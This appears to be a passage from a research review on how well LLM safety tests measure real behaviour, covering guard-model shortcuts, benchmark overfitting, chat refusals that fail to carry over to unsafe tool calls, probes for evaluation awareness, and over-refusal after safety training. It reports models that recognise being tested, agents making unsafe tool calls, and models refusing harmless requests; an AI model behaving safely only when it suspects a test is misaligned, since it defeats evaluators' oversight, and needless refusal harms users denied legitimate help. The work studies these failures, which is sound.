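Feng and colleagues then searched for a small set of attention heads and neurons whose removal would stop the verdict from changing. Removing these parts from seven guards cut the average failure rate from 16.4% to 3.4% and barely affected detection of ordinary harmful responses. The shortcut is therefore partly separable from the guards' useful abilities. But the search started from 300 examples in which the shortcut had already caused an error, so it couldn't have revealed a shortcut that nobody suspected.

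### A perfect score on one test and a poor one on another

In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to give supportive refusals in five areas: suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons, and violence. They then tested it on SORRY-Bench, which has 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. Before scoring, they removed the 37 requests that were also in the training data.

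They also used XSTest, which has 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, and 200 "contrast" requests with similar wording that really are unsafe. The table gives the results without a system prompt:

| Model | SORRY-Bench: complied with unsafe requests | XSTest: refused unsafe contrast requests | XSTest: refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.1% | 59.0% | 13.2% |
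| Fine-tuned | 0.0% | 17.0% | 3.6% |

On XSTest, the fine-tuned model refused far fewer unsafe requests than the original model, although it looks perfectly safe on SORRY-Bench alone. It also refused fewer harmless requests on XSTest, so its SORRY-Bench score didn't come from refusing everything.

Barmina and colleagues suggest that the model treated the contrast requests as outside the five areas it had trained on. But the model also refused SORRY-Bench requests on many subjects outside those areas. Prompt style may be part of the explanation, since SORRY-Bench and the training data both draw on public safety datasets. That shared style would remain after removing 37 exact matches. Different automatic judges scored the two tests, which could account for some of the difference between the results.

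### Refusals in chat and actions with tools

Many models now act as agents, using software tools to send money or change records. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (*Behavior Beyond Text*, 2026) tested whether refusals in chat carry over to such actions. They wrote requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each in three versions: plain chat, tools with an ordinary prompt, and tools with a prompt that put more pressure on the model. They used fixed rules to flag unsafe tool calls, such as requests for protected data.

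Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call with the ordinary tool prompt. The highest share was 66%, for Qwen3-14B with the high-pressure prompt. Command R 7B had the lowest share, partly because it made tool calls for only 11% of harmful requests. All of those calls were unsafe.

The researchers also looked for an internal cause. In each model, they found a direction associated with refusal by comparing harmful and harmless chat requests, much as Hong and colleagues did for reasoning and recall. A prompt's position along it measured the strength of the refusal signal. They then restored the signal on tool prompts to its level on the matching chat prompts and counted how many unsafe calls disappeared:

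| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | Signal weaker with tools? | AUC for predicting unsafe calls | Unsafe calls reversed by restoring the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | Yes | 81% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | Yes | 76% | 20% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | Yes | 77% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | Yes | 79% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | No | 86% | 13% |

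The signal weakened in four of the five models, and a weaker signal was associated with unsafe calls in all five. But restoring the signal reversed fewer than half of the unsafe calls in every model except Gemma. In most reversals, the model made no call at all. When a model still made a call, the call was unsafe 80% to 96% of the time. The signal seems to influence whether a model acts more than how safely it acts.

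Llama's results show that the average signal can be a poor predictor of transfer. Its average signal hardly changed when tools were available, yet 23% of its chat refusals failed to carry over. However, the signal on individual prompts predicted these failures better in Llama than in any other model. An evaluator could therefore use such a signal to monitor tool calls, but would have to run the model on tool prompts. Predicting the failures from chat prompts alone would be harder, and these results don't show that it is possible.

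The tool prompts also mentioned the tools explicitly, so the change in wording may have caused some of the failures. Training is another likely cause. Kutasov and colleagues report that nearly all of the environments used to train Claude 4 to avoid harm were chats without tool calls. When they added tool definitions and more varied instructions to such chats, the model improved faster on the blackmail test and similar tests, even though the tools were useless in the training tasks.

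### Representations that mark a prompt as a test

A model could behave well on a safety test because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*, and several have looked for it in hidden vectors. The usual method is to average the vectors for test prompts and for ordinary prompts, then use the difference between the two averages as a direction that separates the two kinds of prompt. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) uses this method.

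Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found that probes meant to detect evaluation awareness can respond to prompt format instead. She trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests, then rewrote ordinary requests in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice. The probe labelled 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests. When she trained the probe on both groups in both formats, the share fell to 7.2%.

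The second probe may still have learned to recognise datasets rather than tests, because all its conversational "test" prompts came from one dialogue dataset and all its conversational "ordinary" prompts came from another source. A blind classifier reveals the same problem in contamination research. Neither probe labelled any prompt from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as a test, although an earlier study that Devbunova cites found that probes consistently flagged safety benchmarks.

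*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair have the same task, style and length, and differ only in whether the wording suggests a test or real use. This removes most differences in format, but a probe trained on these pairs might learn to detect explicit mentions of testing, which many safety prompts don't contain.

A model's ability to recognise tests is also only loosely related to its behaviour. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to tell test conversations from real ones. The best model had an AUC of 71.4%, compared with 81.9% for people. On Devbunova's prompts, which separate format from purpose, the best AUC was 62.2%.

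In a separate experiment with 35 models, average compliance with harmful requests was 18.0%. It fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real. A model can therefore become more cautious without treating the situation as a test. Of 15 correlations between measures of awareness and its effects, only one was statistically significant.

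Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to read hidden vectors without choosing a direction in advance. One copy of a model explains a vector in words, another tries to reconstruct the vector from that explanation, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. In a test for destructive actions while coding, the explanations indicated awareness of being tested in 16% of cases, even though the model never mentioned it in its output. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified problems and under 1% for real conversations. Anthropic warns that the explanations sometimes contain invented details, so these percentages are rough.

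In a June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. None of this work shows whether a model trained on a particular test, because a model can recognise a scenario as artificial without having seen it before, and can train on a harmful prompt that looks ordinary.

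### Geometry and safety training

No published study appears to have used intrinsic dimension, compression or a kernel measure to detect contamination of a safety benchmark. The closest work examines how safety training changes representations, or how near a prompt is to the training data.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, studied why models refuse harmless requests after safety training. They created harmless requests by removing only the harmful part of each training prompt, so that a request about stealing documents from a filing cabinet became one about retrieving them legally. After training on a mixture of harmful and ordinary prompts, a version of Llama 3 went from refusing 3.6% of these requests to refusing 71.4%. When the researchers reworded the requests more loosely and dropped some details, the rate fell to 45.4%. The model had learned to refuse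 in response to some of the harmless wording as well as the harmful intent.

They then measured cosine similarity in Llama 2 after training it to refuse harmful prompts. The vectors of harmless requests it refused were closer to those of the altered training prompts than the vectors of harmless requests it answered. This doesn't establish that distance from the training data predicts refusal, because the vectors came from the last token before the response, and the model refused about 95% of the altered prompts. Two prompts could have similar vectors there because the model was about to refuse both, whatever their wording. Braun raises a similar objection to contamination probes, which can detect competence instead of contamination.

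*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) compared several measures of how fine-tuning changed the representations in three guard models. One was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among items in two sets of representations. CKA and the separation between safe and unsafe classes predicted the guards' behaviour better than the distance the vectors had moved. Three models are too few to establish a general rule, and the study didn't vary the models' exposure to a test.

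A low rank could also reflect a stock apology in the training data, whether or not the model had memorized any test prompts. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) found that the change made by one kind of safety training had an effective rank of 1 in the first ten layers, with a peak around layer 20. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) found that a related measure of rank in a small OLMo-2 model depended on how varied the opening words of the training refusals were.

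### An experiment that would test the idea

Researchers could test whether geometry reveals narrow safety training by deliberately training a model narrowly. They would first write perhaps 2,000 pairs of requests, each with a harmful request and a similarly worded harmless one. They would then split the pairs randomly into two exchangeable sets, A and B, and could check the split with a blind classifier.

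They would then fine-tune some copies of a model on set A and others on set B, with refusals for the harmful requests and helpful answers for the harmless ones. Every request would be familiar to some copies and new to others, so its wording couldn't explain a consistent difference between them. Some copies would see their requests only as plain chat, while others would see them in several formats. Ideally, the resulting models would score equally well on the original test but behave differently on new formats. Because any post-training can change effective rank, the experiment would also need control copies given the same amount of training on unrelated conversations.

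Next, the researchers would measure intrinsic dimension, effective rank and a kernel measure on equal numbers of requests, using vectors taken before the response. They would choose the layer and predict the direction of change in advance. To avoid merely detecting an upcoming refusal, they would compare seen and unseen requests that a copy refuses equally often, and repeat the measurements with vectors averaged over the whole request.

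Finally, they would test every copy on formats absent from its training, such as tool calls, long conversations and other languages, and include harmless requests to catch excessive refusal. Comparing sets A and B within each copy would show whether geometry detects exposure, and comparing copies would show whether it predicts transfer. The second comparison would need dozens of fine-tuned models, since a correlation across five could easily be chance.

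The geometric measures would also have to predict transfer better than a quick test, such as measuring the refusal rate on 50 requests in a new format. Otherwise, an evaluator would do better to run that test.
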